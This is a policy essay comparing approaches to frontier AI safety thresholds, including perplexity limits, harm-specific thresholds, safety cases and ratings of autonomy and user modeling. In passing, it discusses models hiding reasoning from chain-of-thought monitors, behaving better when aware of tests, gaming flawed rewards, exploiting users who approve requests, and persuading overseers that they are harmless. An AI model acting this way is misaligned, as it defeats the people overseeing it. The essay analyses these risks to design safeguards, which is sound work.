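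The loss figures published so far can't be compared across companies. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but this doesn't make Claude the better model, because OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which Anthropic doesn't have. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) adds that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "unlikely" a probability of 1/16. One treats it as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4, although the predictions were equally good. Companies could make the figures comparable by averaging over characters instead of tokens and letting an outside body test every model on the same secret text.

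Another advantage is that developers can measure perplexity early, before reinforcement learning has taught the model to carry out long tasks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows why an early measurement might be valuable. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732, and Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Falling from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about a year and a half at the old rate but about eleven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to design and run new tests. The new rate is uncertain, since OpenAI admits that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

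The best argument for a general scale is that it might give warning of dangers nobody has thought to list. Policies have thresholds for biological weapons because someone foresaw that danger. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A limit on general capability would apply even without tests for those abilities. But the limit is hard to set if nobody knows what a model at 0.69 will be able to do, because a limit of 0.75 could then be needlessly strict or already too late.

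Tying the first limit to monitoring partly solves the problem. Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to catch misbehavior. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that as perplexity improves, models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Developers could measure how much a model can do this way at each level of loss, and set the first limit where reading its reasoning is no longer enough to catch misbehavior. Pachocki would have them stay below such a limit until they had, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

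### Same score, different systems

The main objection is that much of what makes a system useful or dangerous comes after pretraining. The figures for the four OpenAI models are from 机器之心. The capability index is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
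|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. OpenAI also rated o1 a higher CBRN risk than GPT-4o, although their losses were equal. Mowshowitz also notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A policy that used only perplexity would have shown hardly any change in the period when models learned to reason at length.

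These examples weaken the case for perplexity more than the case for a single scale. The capability index is also a single number, and it does separate GPT-4o from o3. However, evaluators can calculate it only after the later training, and it covers only abilities that have benchmarks. It therefore lacks perplexity's two best advantages, early measurement and some warning of unexpected abilities.

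Neither number would reflect a system's tools and permissions. Suppose a company builds two products on one pretrained model. It trains the first as a companion for lonely people, and its only tool is a store of each user's past conversations. It trains the second to maintain computer networks and lets it run for days without approval. The first is strong at user modeling, while the second has far more granted autonomy and could do far more damage to a hospital's computers. Both products have the same perplexity, because OpenAI's proposal measures the pretrained model they share.

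A hard limit would also give companies a reason to make their scores look worse. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. According to 机器之心, one problem is that a developer could change the last part of pretraining, or mix in a different training objective, and get a worse loss without making the finished product worse. By contrast, to report a lower score on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a weaker product or lie.

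Kaplan also worries that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by using more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Mistakes in the rewards can then teach a model to get a high score by any means that works. In Anthropic's automated audits of its latest generation, the bigger models misbehaved less. Scores for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges, because Fable was also the most aware that it might be in a test. A model that predicts text better may well behave better and also be harder to monitor, and its perplexity cannot show which effect matters more.

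### Using the score to start deeper checks

Supporters of a single scale can reply that it only has to show when deeper checks should begin. Pachocki himself would base the limits on perplexity and other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Some mistakes are tolerable when the scale is used this way. A false alarm over GPT-4.5, for example, would have meant some extra testing for OpenAI.

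This reply works well for dangers that arrive with a stronger pretrained model. It works less well for o3, because the loss had barely moved and so would not have raised an alarm. A general capability index would miss cases like o3 less often the more closely different abilities rise together, but it would still miss a change in permissions. A policy would need other triggers for a large run of reinforcement learning, a powerful new tool, or permission to act without approval.

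Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that the score cannot determine which safeguards a model needs. After a high score raises the alarm, evaluators still have to find out whether the model can help make a weapon, work unsupervised for days or persuade a widower to hand over his savings. Blocking dangerous biology questions would not protect the widower. A general limit could still slow development as a whole when people are losing the ability to follow what models do. A company could adopt one for that purpose whether it organized its safeguards by kind of harm or by property.

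## The case for thresholds by kind of harm

A general score doesn't specify what could go wrong or which safeguards would help. Developers who set thresholds by kind of harm start with those questions. On this view, autonomy and user modeling matter because they can help cause particular disasters, and a policy should count them where they could.

### Working back from the harm

Google explains the method most clearly. It sets each threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow a path to severe harm, meaning that a model lacking any one of them could not follow it.

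Suppose the harm is a cyberattack that shuts down every hospital in a region. The attackers have to find an unrepaired flaw in the hospitals' software, work out how to break in through it, and spend days or weeks moving through the network without getting caught. A group of skilled hackers can do most of this themselves and may need a model only to find the flaw. An attacker with no training needs a model that can do all of it.

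A model opens the gang's path if it can find flaws. It opens the man's path only if it can also exploit them and run a long operation without help. A model with only this last ability, autonomy, opens neither path. It could work unsupervised for a month on somebody's tax records, for example, and be no use for attacking a hospital. But a model that can already find and exploit flaws becomes much more dangerous when it gains autonomy, since far more people hold grudges than can hack. The threshold for the man's path should therefore include autonomy as one of the abilities required for the harm.

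OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company had rated "critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". A model that could run a warehouse alone for as long as Astra could work unguided would not have met the threshold.

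Tracing the path also helps a developer choose safeguards, because it shows who is likely to attack. Google recommends a level of protection against theft for each of its critical thresholds, using a scale from the research organization RAND that goes up to 5. "Level 2+" is level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

| Threshold | Protection | Google's main reason |
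|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 2+ | The groups that would gain most from the model's help probably lack the means to steal it |
| Cyberattack | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defenses could limit the damage |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society has ways to defend itself |
| Faster AI research | 3 | A thief could use the model to build more powerful ones, though the weights are only part of what speeds up research |
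| Fully automated AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computers could soon have capabilities well beyond the other thresholds |

An autonomy score would not lead to these recommendations. Two models might be equally able to work alone, but if one can automate AI research and the other can only process insurance claims, they will attract very different thieves. But three of the five thresholds get the same level of protection, so the method separates the harms less finely than one might expect, at least for theft.

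OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires different safeguards for different kinds of harm. At the "high" threshold, all three of its categories require protection against model theft. The category for biological and chemical weapons and the one for cybersecurity also require safeguards against misuse. Only cybersecurity requires safeguards against a misaligned model when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, because a model that is good at hacking might break out of the company's controls.

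The Frontier Model Forum also argues that most governments already recognize the dangers that frontier safety policies cover, and that international law addresses some of them, while views on other AI risks may vary between cultures. Companies in different countries can probably agree that a model should not help anyone make nerve gas, but they would find it much harder to agree on how well a model may understand its users.

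### Why autonomy lost its own threshold

In 2024, Anthropic decided that its threshold for autonomous replication did not warrant ASL-3 safeguards and made it a checkpoint instead. Working back from the harm helps explain why. A model that copies itself to a rented server and pays the bill has not yet hurt anyone. To cause a catastrophe, it would also need something harmful to do with its copies and a way to keep them running once people noticed and tried to shut them down.

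The safeguards were also a poor match for the danger. Anthropic describes its ASL-3 deployment rules as mainly a defense against chemical and biological weapons, and it met them by building filters that block dangerous requests and answers. These filters would do little to stop a model from renting a server. The checkpoint kept the useful part of the old threshold, a signal for evaluators to investigate further.

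OpenAI reached a similar position by splitting its old "model autonomy" category into three. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category because it saw a distinct path to harm, in which AI capabilities advance faster than people can follow. It moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to its research categories because it thought its accounts of how they might cause severe harm were not well developed enough.

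Long-range autonomy can still affect the safeguards. OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a major cyberattack, without human direction. This includes tricking people where the attack requires it, so the definition also covers persuasion. If such a model also reaches "high" or "critical" in a tracked category, OpenAI proposes requiring a report on its safeguards against misalignment. This is close to rating autonomy separately without letting that rating trigger requirements by itself.

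Even where the Frontier Model Forum lists "advanced autonomous behavior" among the domains on which its members are converging, its examples are ways for things to go wrong, such as systems that pursue goals people never intended or that improve themselves faster than anyone can oversee. A model that can work unaided for a month may do neither.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that OpenAI's framework applies only to dangers that someone has already named and can measure. He thought autonomy was advancing too quickly to leave in a research category. More generally, he thought developers were bound to fail if they defended only against moves they could describe in detail, because a system smarter than they were might find others.

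The objection is a good one as long as developers have no reliable way to find new paths. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Every company got between 0% and 10% for its commitments to find kinds of danger that nobody had yet listed. OpenAI has since conceded part of the point, announcing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current framework.

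### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
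- **Net new:** the same attacker could not have done it at the same scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people suffer the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did "not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which one it failed. It seems to have been severity, because OpenAI stresses in the same sentence that the framework is only for harms that meet a specific definition of "severe". Mowshowitz thought the last criterion was the only one that could technically exclude persuasion. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing its criteria but found that it does not explain why the excluded risks fail them.

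OpenAI argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, such as standards and laws that help people tell where content came from. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company itself would rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead of testing for persuasion as a catastrophic risk before release.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an AI safety researcher from outside the company found it reasonable for OpenAI to handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service, partly because it is hard to test for before release. He also considered the danger vaguer and more ambivalent than help with a chemical weapon. As an example of this ambivalence, Goldman and Kahn cite researchers at Cornell and MIT who found that conversations with a chatbot could get people to question conspiracy theories.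 Under a threshold on the ability to change minds, that result would count against the model.

Other experts told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was making a mistake. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to some people, such as children or those who know little about AI. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that helps people detect manipulated content, noted that models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing it.

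Radsch's objection is really to the definition of severe harm. If a chatbot talks one child into hurting himself, the harm is terrible, but a policy for disasters with thousands of victims will not cover it unless such cases are very common. OpenAI can reasonably reply that it has other rules for such harms. Whether those rules are good enough is a separate question from whether persuasion belongs in a frontier safety policy.

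Mowshowitz's objection is harder to answer in this way. He accepts that much of today's persuasion risk is ordinary and reversible, but argues that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that it was harmless, and those who would have to stop it might then no longer want to. Monitoring after release works when a company can spot an influence campaign in its records and close the accounts, but much less well if no one looks until the damage has begun and the people looking are among those the model has persuaded.

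OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion out therefore makes more sense for the models of 2025 than for much more persuasive ones, which the framework was meant to prepare for. OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category, as it did with autonomy, and kept studying it with little extra effort. A developer can also work back from harm without leaving persuasion out, as Google does with its exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

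### From fixed levels to safety arguments

Thresholds by kind of harm work best when testers can tell whether a model has crossed one, and Anthropic found that they often could not. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

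Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives it as one of three reasons for rewriting its policy. The second was that governments moved slowly. The company had hoped they would act as models crossed its thresholds, but its own uncertainty weakened the case for action. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels. RAND's level 5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible", according to the RAND report that Anthropic cites.

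According to GovAI, another of Anthropic's reasons was that crossing a threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause, which gave it an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed one. An ambiguous test result would strengthen that incentive.

One alternative is to require a safety case, a method from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The developer has to explain why a model will not cause the disaster in a given use, rather than decide whether the model is just above or below a threshold. The explanation can draw on the model's abilities, propensities and access, and on the people watching it.

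OpenAI's framework lists five claims that could support such an argument. To show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, the company could claim one or more of them. It could say that the model cannot act autonomously, that it reliably applies human values, or that it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm. It could also say that overseers would catch any dangerous action in time, or that the system lacks the permissions to take one.

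Suppose a company wants an agent to manage its accounts for weeks without help. The company cannot use the first claim, since the agent has to be autonomous to do the job. It could still have a person approve every large payment, or bar the agent from making payments at all. An autonomy rating would help reviewers see which arguments are still available, but they would need the other facts to determine the safeguards.

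Google already adds a safety case to its assessment when a model reaches a critical threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents earlier, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

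Arguments may bind a company less than levels do. An outsider can check whether a model has reached a level and whether the promised safeguards are in place. But someone has to judge whether an argument is good enough, and that person may work for the company that wants to release the model.

Anthropic's rewrite gives this worry some support. According to GovAI, the company used to promise that once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It dropped that promise and now only recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" instead. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause. It now promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals, on which it will grade its own progress, and Risk Reports every three to six months that explain its reasoning and assess the overall risk. Outside review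 of the reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances, so GovAI worries that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, but became more positive after a closer look. It thinks an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise the company won't keep. The older policy also let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic did not remove any existing protections, and it still commits to at least its ASL-3 safeguards for models that cross its weapons thresholds, whatever its rivals do.

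The SaferAI study suggests that the older policies were not very binding either. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision from the twelve policies for each criterion would have scored 54%. A common fault was wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

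These scores measure what companies wrote and may not reflect what they do. They also predate Anthropic's third version, so the switch to arguments cannot explain them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's 2025 version, which has fixed thresholds but does not say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The reviewer concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". A precise threshold does not bind a company much if the company can decide for itself what response is sufficient.

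Companies can make safety cases more binding by assigning someone to argue against them and giving reviewers the power to stop the work. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training guidelines, a second employee must write a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto a training run. But all of these people work for OpenAI, and the company was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

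### A little help on many paths

Under Google's rules, a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as acceptably safe to develop further and release, because it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to any of the severe scenarios. But evaluators check each threshold separately, so a property that helps moderately with many kinds of harm might never bring a model to any of them.

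Suppose there are ten paths to catastrophe, each with a 0.1% chance of happening this year, and a developer sets each threshold at the point where a model would double that chance. One model doubles the chance on a single path, so it crosses a threshold and adds 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. Another is much more autonomous and better at reading people, and raises the chance by half on all ten paths. It crosses no threshold but adds 0.5 points, five times as much. Real risks are much harder to estimate, but the problem does not depend on the exact numbers.

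Autonomy and user modeling could plausibly work this way. Most attacks require a lot of tedious work, and many require fooling a supplier, a guard or an employee. A model that is fairly good at both would make almost any attack somewhat easier.

A developer could respond by lowering every threshold, but the thresholds would then cover many models that pose no real danger. Google's tracked levels cover some smaller contributions, though so far only for CBRN weapons and misalignment. Its evaluators also consider agency across all the risks, but Google doesn't describe a step in which they add up agency's effects.

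Google's thresholds for AI research are a better precedent. Google includes them partly because the ability to do AI research could raise the risk on several paths at once, through misuse as well as misalignment. Someone who wants a threshold for autonomy can make the same argument. Defenders of the present system would have to show either that autonomy matters less across these paths than research ability does, or that a very autonomous model would nearly always be good enough at hacking, biology or research to cross an existing threshold first.

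## The case for rating each property separately

A policy that checks one kind of harm at a time can underestimate the effect of a property that makes many harms a little worse. One remedy is to rate the property itself. Several researchers have proposed scales for this, though mostly for finished products rather than for frontier safety policies. None proposes exactly the three ratings of autonomy, user modeling and harm capacity, but they describe in some detail what a separate rating could look like and what it could be used for.

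### Profiles of four systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent from 0 to 5 on each of four properties. They adapted their autonomy scale from the levels for self-driving cars. At level 1, a system can automate a single task, and a person directly oversees everything else. At level 3, it does most of the work alone but relies on a person for critical decisions. At level 4, it can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and a person keeps watch in case those circumstances change. At level 5, it does everything without oversight or control.

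Efficacy, their nearest equivalent to harm capacity, runs from 0 for a system that can only observe to 5 for one with almost full control of a physical environment. Goal complexity runs from having no goal to generating new goals without limit. Generality runs from being unable to do any task to doing the full range of human mental work. They scored four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
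|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its own moves, though people start and end its games, and it can't affect anything beyond the board. Claude has the same autonomy score but can operate a browser and other software, so its mistakes can affect the outside world. A single total would hide differences like this. The Waymo car's total is 14 and Claude's is 13, but the car needs testing on real roads, while Claude needs limits on which accounts it can use.

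Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest different precautions for each property. For a system at autonomy level 1, periodic review may be enough, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy determines how much safety work a developer should do, from basic controls for a simulated agent to full impact assessments for a robot or a system that runs a power grid. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check the system's work. Anyone can compare a summary with a human-written one, but judging a long plan with many competing aims takes more advanced methods. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough. This outlines a policy in which each property has its own score and triggers its own precautions, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give only examples of what each level requires.

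They also think some scores are acceptable only in combination with others. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are very limited, and it reliably does what people want. A system becomes more autonomous only as people direct it less often or less firmly. At level 5 nobody is left to stop a mistake, so the damage depends on what the system can affect.

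Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a month and gets ten of them wrong, and a person approving each payment would catch nine of the ten. If payments are capped at $50, dropping the approvals raises the company's maximum monthly loss from $50 to $500. If payments are capped at $100,000, it raises the maximum loss from $100,000 to $1 million. Autonomy increases equally in both cases, but most companies could accept the increase only with the lower cap. Someone needs to know both the autonomy score and the harm capacity score to see that difference.

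### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues rate only granted autonomy. They illustrate their five user roles with a single agent, which a user asks to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

- **Level 1, operator:** the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** they divide up the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
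- **Level 3, consultant:** the agent does the work but asks the user for preferences, such as which literature to explore further.
- **Level 4, approver:** the agent stops only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off on the report's format.
- **Level 5, observer:** the agent writes the whole report, and the user can only read its activity logs or switch it off.

Because an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, a developer can promise not to exceed a given level. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to back up such promises. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or METR, a working agent and an argument that it stays at or below a certain level. That body would test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with its present model, tools and surroundings. If the developer added a tool, it would have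 to renew the certificate.

To find an agent's level, an evaluator would have it attempt some tasks with no help, then with a person giving approvals, then with a person giving advice, and so on until it succeeded often enough. This test doesn't quite isolate how independently the developer meant the agent to run. A clumsy agent built to run alone would fail without help, so it would not count as fully autonomous.

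Feng and colleagues also criticize the thresholds in Anthropic's and Google's policies of the time, some of which depended on whether a model could complete certain tasks autonomously. Suppose one agent can earn money alone, and another can do it only if a person clicks "approve". Under a pass-or-fail test, only the first would count as dangerous, although the risks may be about the same.

This is a good criticism when the danger is a criminal who wants the money and will approve every request. It is weaker when the danger is an agent that acts against its user's wishes, because requiring approval is then a real safeguard, provided the user reads the request. Feng and colleagues worry that users may not, and ask how to keep bored users from approving everything and how to stop a misaligned agent from taking advantage of them.

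A scale that rates only permission doesn't help a company decide how much permission to give an agent. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how ExxonMobil makes that decision. They criticize Feng and colleagues for offering no way to assess what an agent can do or what its actions might lead to, and they use two scales of their own.

The capability scale runs from C1, such as a model that recognizes patterns, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. The permission scale runs from A1 to A5, with nicknames for the human role: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". An agent's capability level sets the highest permission it can have. Reviewers then lower the permission, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the agent instead of deploying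 it.

ExxonMobil runs two of its agents one level below what they could manage. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is at C4 because it can pursue a goal through many steps, but it works at A3, where a person supervises it and approves important repairs. A badly run repair could corrupt other data. The other agent helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but works at A2, where it only gives advice. Its conclusions are hard to verify independently, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

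In both cases the company withheld permission because of the damage a mistake could do, which is close to harm capacity. Zheng and colleagues don't score that damage, leaving it to ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires. So the company rates capability and granted autonomy separately and uses judgment for the harm. The two cases show that a large company can work this way, but Zheng and colleagues report no figures on errors or incidents, so we can't tell whether doing so made either agent safer.

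The sensor-data agent also raises a problem for anyone who rates models before release. It combines several smaller agents that are each at C3, but together they reach C4. A developer that rated only the parts would have missed the higher rating.

### Letting autonomy raise the tier

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lets a high autonomy rating lead to stricter rules on who may use an AI system, even when the system's capability would not. The model has three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and is open to anyone. Tier 2 is for research and development, with more checks on users as capability rises. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems, which only vetted organizations may use. The provider logs what these organizations do and can cut off their access, and nobody can download the weights.

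Regulators or a standards body would rate each system on capability, autonomy, the stakes in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The system would then go into the highest tier that any of these ratings indicated. The autonomy scale has five levels:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only responds to direct prompts |
| 1 | Uses tools within a single turn, with a person's confirmation |
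| 2 | Carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints |
| 3 | Works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world |
| 4 | Can acquire resources, create further agents or change its own deployment |

Autonomy levels 3 and 4 push a system toward Tier 3 even if its capability would put it in Tier 2. Toh and Jain reason that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any misuse or malfunction.

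This is the kind of trigger that Anthropic gave up in 2024, and it can go too far. An agent that spends months ordering stock for a small hardware store has authority to act in the outside world, so it is at level 3. Under a literal reading, the store would need the same vetting as a defense contractor with a frontier model. The phrase "push toward" leaves some room for common sense. But if autonomy multiplies consequences, a high autonomy score should matter much less where the consequences are small, and a rule that takes the highest rating cannot allow for that.

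Toh and Jain themselves describe a further difficulty with downloadable models. Once the weights are public, anyone can put a model inside an agent and give it tools, and the developer may never find out. A model that was at level 0 when regulators rated it could then be working at level 3.

### Danger in the combination

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, thinks the worst risks come from AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning skill at mental tasks. He argues that this combination makes people so effective, and that an AI system with all three properties could replace people altogether and escape their control. A system that lacks one of them is easier to manage, because a narrow system can't do much outside its field, a passive one waits for instructions, and people can outdo a weak one.

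He wants the law to reflect this by holding developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Every company responsible for the system would share the liability, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could qualify for a "safe harbor" from strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, that it used little computing power, or that it was guaranteed to be safe and controllable. The developer would then face only ordinary liability for carelessness.

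In most cases the developer would have to submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. A system would count as passive only if its ability to act alone stayed very limited "even under modest modification", which partly addresses the problem of people turning a downloaded model into an agent.

Aguirre sees liability as a quick first step, because regulation takes years. Later, regulators would sort systems into tiers by counting their strong properties:

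| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None | No requirements | No requirements |
| RT-1 | One | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| RT-2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus a permanent kill switch and other protections |

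Another tier, RT-4, covers any model that exceeds a cap on computing power. Nobody could build such a model without an international agreement to lift the cap.

If Aguirre is right, regulators have to rate autonomy, generality and intelligence separately to know whether a system has all three, but the strictest rules would apply only to systems that do. A developer could avoid those rules by weakening whichever property its customers would miss least. A company that sells an expert assistant for many professions could limit its autonomy, and a robot maker could limit its robots to narrow tasks. If each strong property triggered its own requirements, weakening one would not remove the requirements triggered by the others.

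The argument works best for loss of control and much less well for weapons. A system that knows more about viruses than any virologist, but only answers questions about them, is strong only in intelligence. It therefore belongs in RT-1, alongside GPT-4, which Aguirre counts as strong only in generality. The virus system would also qualify for a safe harbor on two grounds. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that such a system "should probably go in a higher tier". That amounts to adding a threshold for a particular kind of harm, because nothing in the three properties explains why expertise in viruses is more dangerous than expertise in chess.

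*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) borrows Aguirre's diagram of the three properties. The report has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is the widest support the idea has received, although several contributors come from the Future of Life Institute, with which Aguirre is affiliated. The report sets research priorities and is "not a policy document", so none of the companies has agreed to rate anything this way.

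Bengio and colleagues give three examples of systems that are easy to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but they think it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could only drive.

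Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the Waymo, a self-driving car, an efficacy score of 4 out of 5, so they would not call such a car harmless. Their view is compatible with calling it harmless in the sense that it is very unlikely to take over the world, because it can still kill a pedestrian. A rating of how dangerous a system is therefore depends on which danger the raters have in mind, even when they use similar properties.

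The Consensus lists one line of research for limiting each property. To limit autonomy, researchers can put an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what it can affect. To limit generality, they can try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous subjects, though they have struggled to make this last. To limit intelligence, they can find ways to match a system's intelligence to the task's difficulty and danger, since many everyday requests don't need the best model.

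Two of these methods seem to limit harm capacity rather than the properties their labels suggest. An agent in a sandbox has less access, but it can still work for a week without consulting anyone, so it keeps its autonomy. A model whose knowledge of how to grow pathogens has been removed can still write poems, contracts and software, so it is almost as general as before. This is some evidence that harm capacity deserves its own rating, since people who set out to limit other properties end up limiting it.

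### User modeling has no sponsor

None of these proposals rates user modeling separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count ChatGPT-3.5's influence on how people think and decide as part of its efficacy. On their scale, a chatbot that changed people's minds by studying each of them would score the same as one that was equally persuasive with a standard speech. Toh and Jain mention persuasion, but only as one of several dangerous abilities that evaluators should test when they rate capability.

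In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human about the AI he would still permit, Aguirre calls personalized persuasion and manipulation "a significant threat", but he doesn't include this danger in his three properties. A companion app that studied its users closely but had no power to do anything except talk could qualify for a safe harbor because it was passive. He would deal with such apps through laws on privacy, data rights and manipulation, and through AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

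The closest thing to a rating of user modeling is in *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026), in which an independent researcher scores systems from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of self-directed behavior. One of them, "social agency", covers contacting people unprompted, modeling their emotions, and enforcing boundaries in a relationship. Because these are scored together, the score can't show how well a system understands the person it is talking to. It also measures initiative rather than danger. Presgraves gave ChatGPT a 1 and gave Airi, his own companion system, a 4. He discloses the conflict of interest, but the paper includes no one else's ratings to compare with his.

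*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of evaluating agents and sorts them under five headings: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behavior, and consistency over time. The headings don't include user modeling or harm capacity.

Several published writers argue for a separate autonomy rating. A separate harm capacity rating has partial support from writers who rate something similar, such as "efficacy" or the stakes in a field. The best precedents for rating user modeling are OpenAI's old persuasion score and Google's manipulation threshold, which both concern a model's influence on users more than its understanding of them. Anyone who wants all three ratings in a frontier safety policy will have to develop much of the argument themselves.

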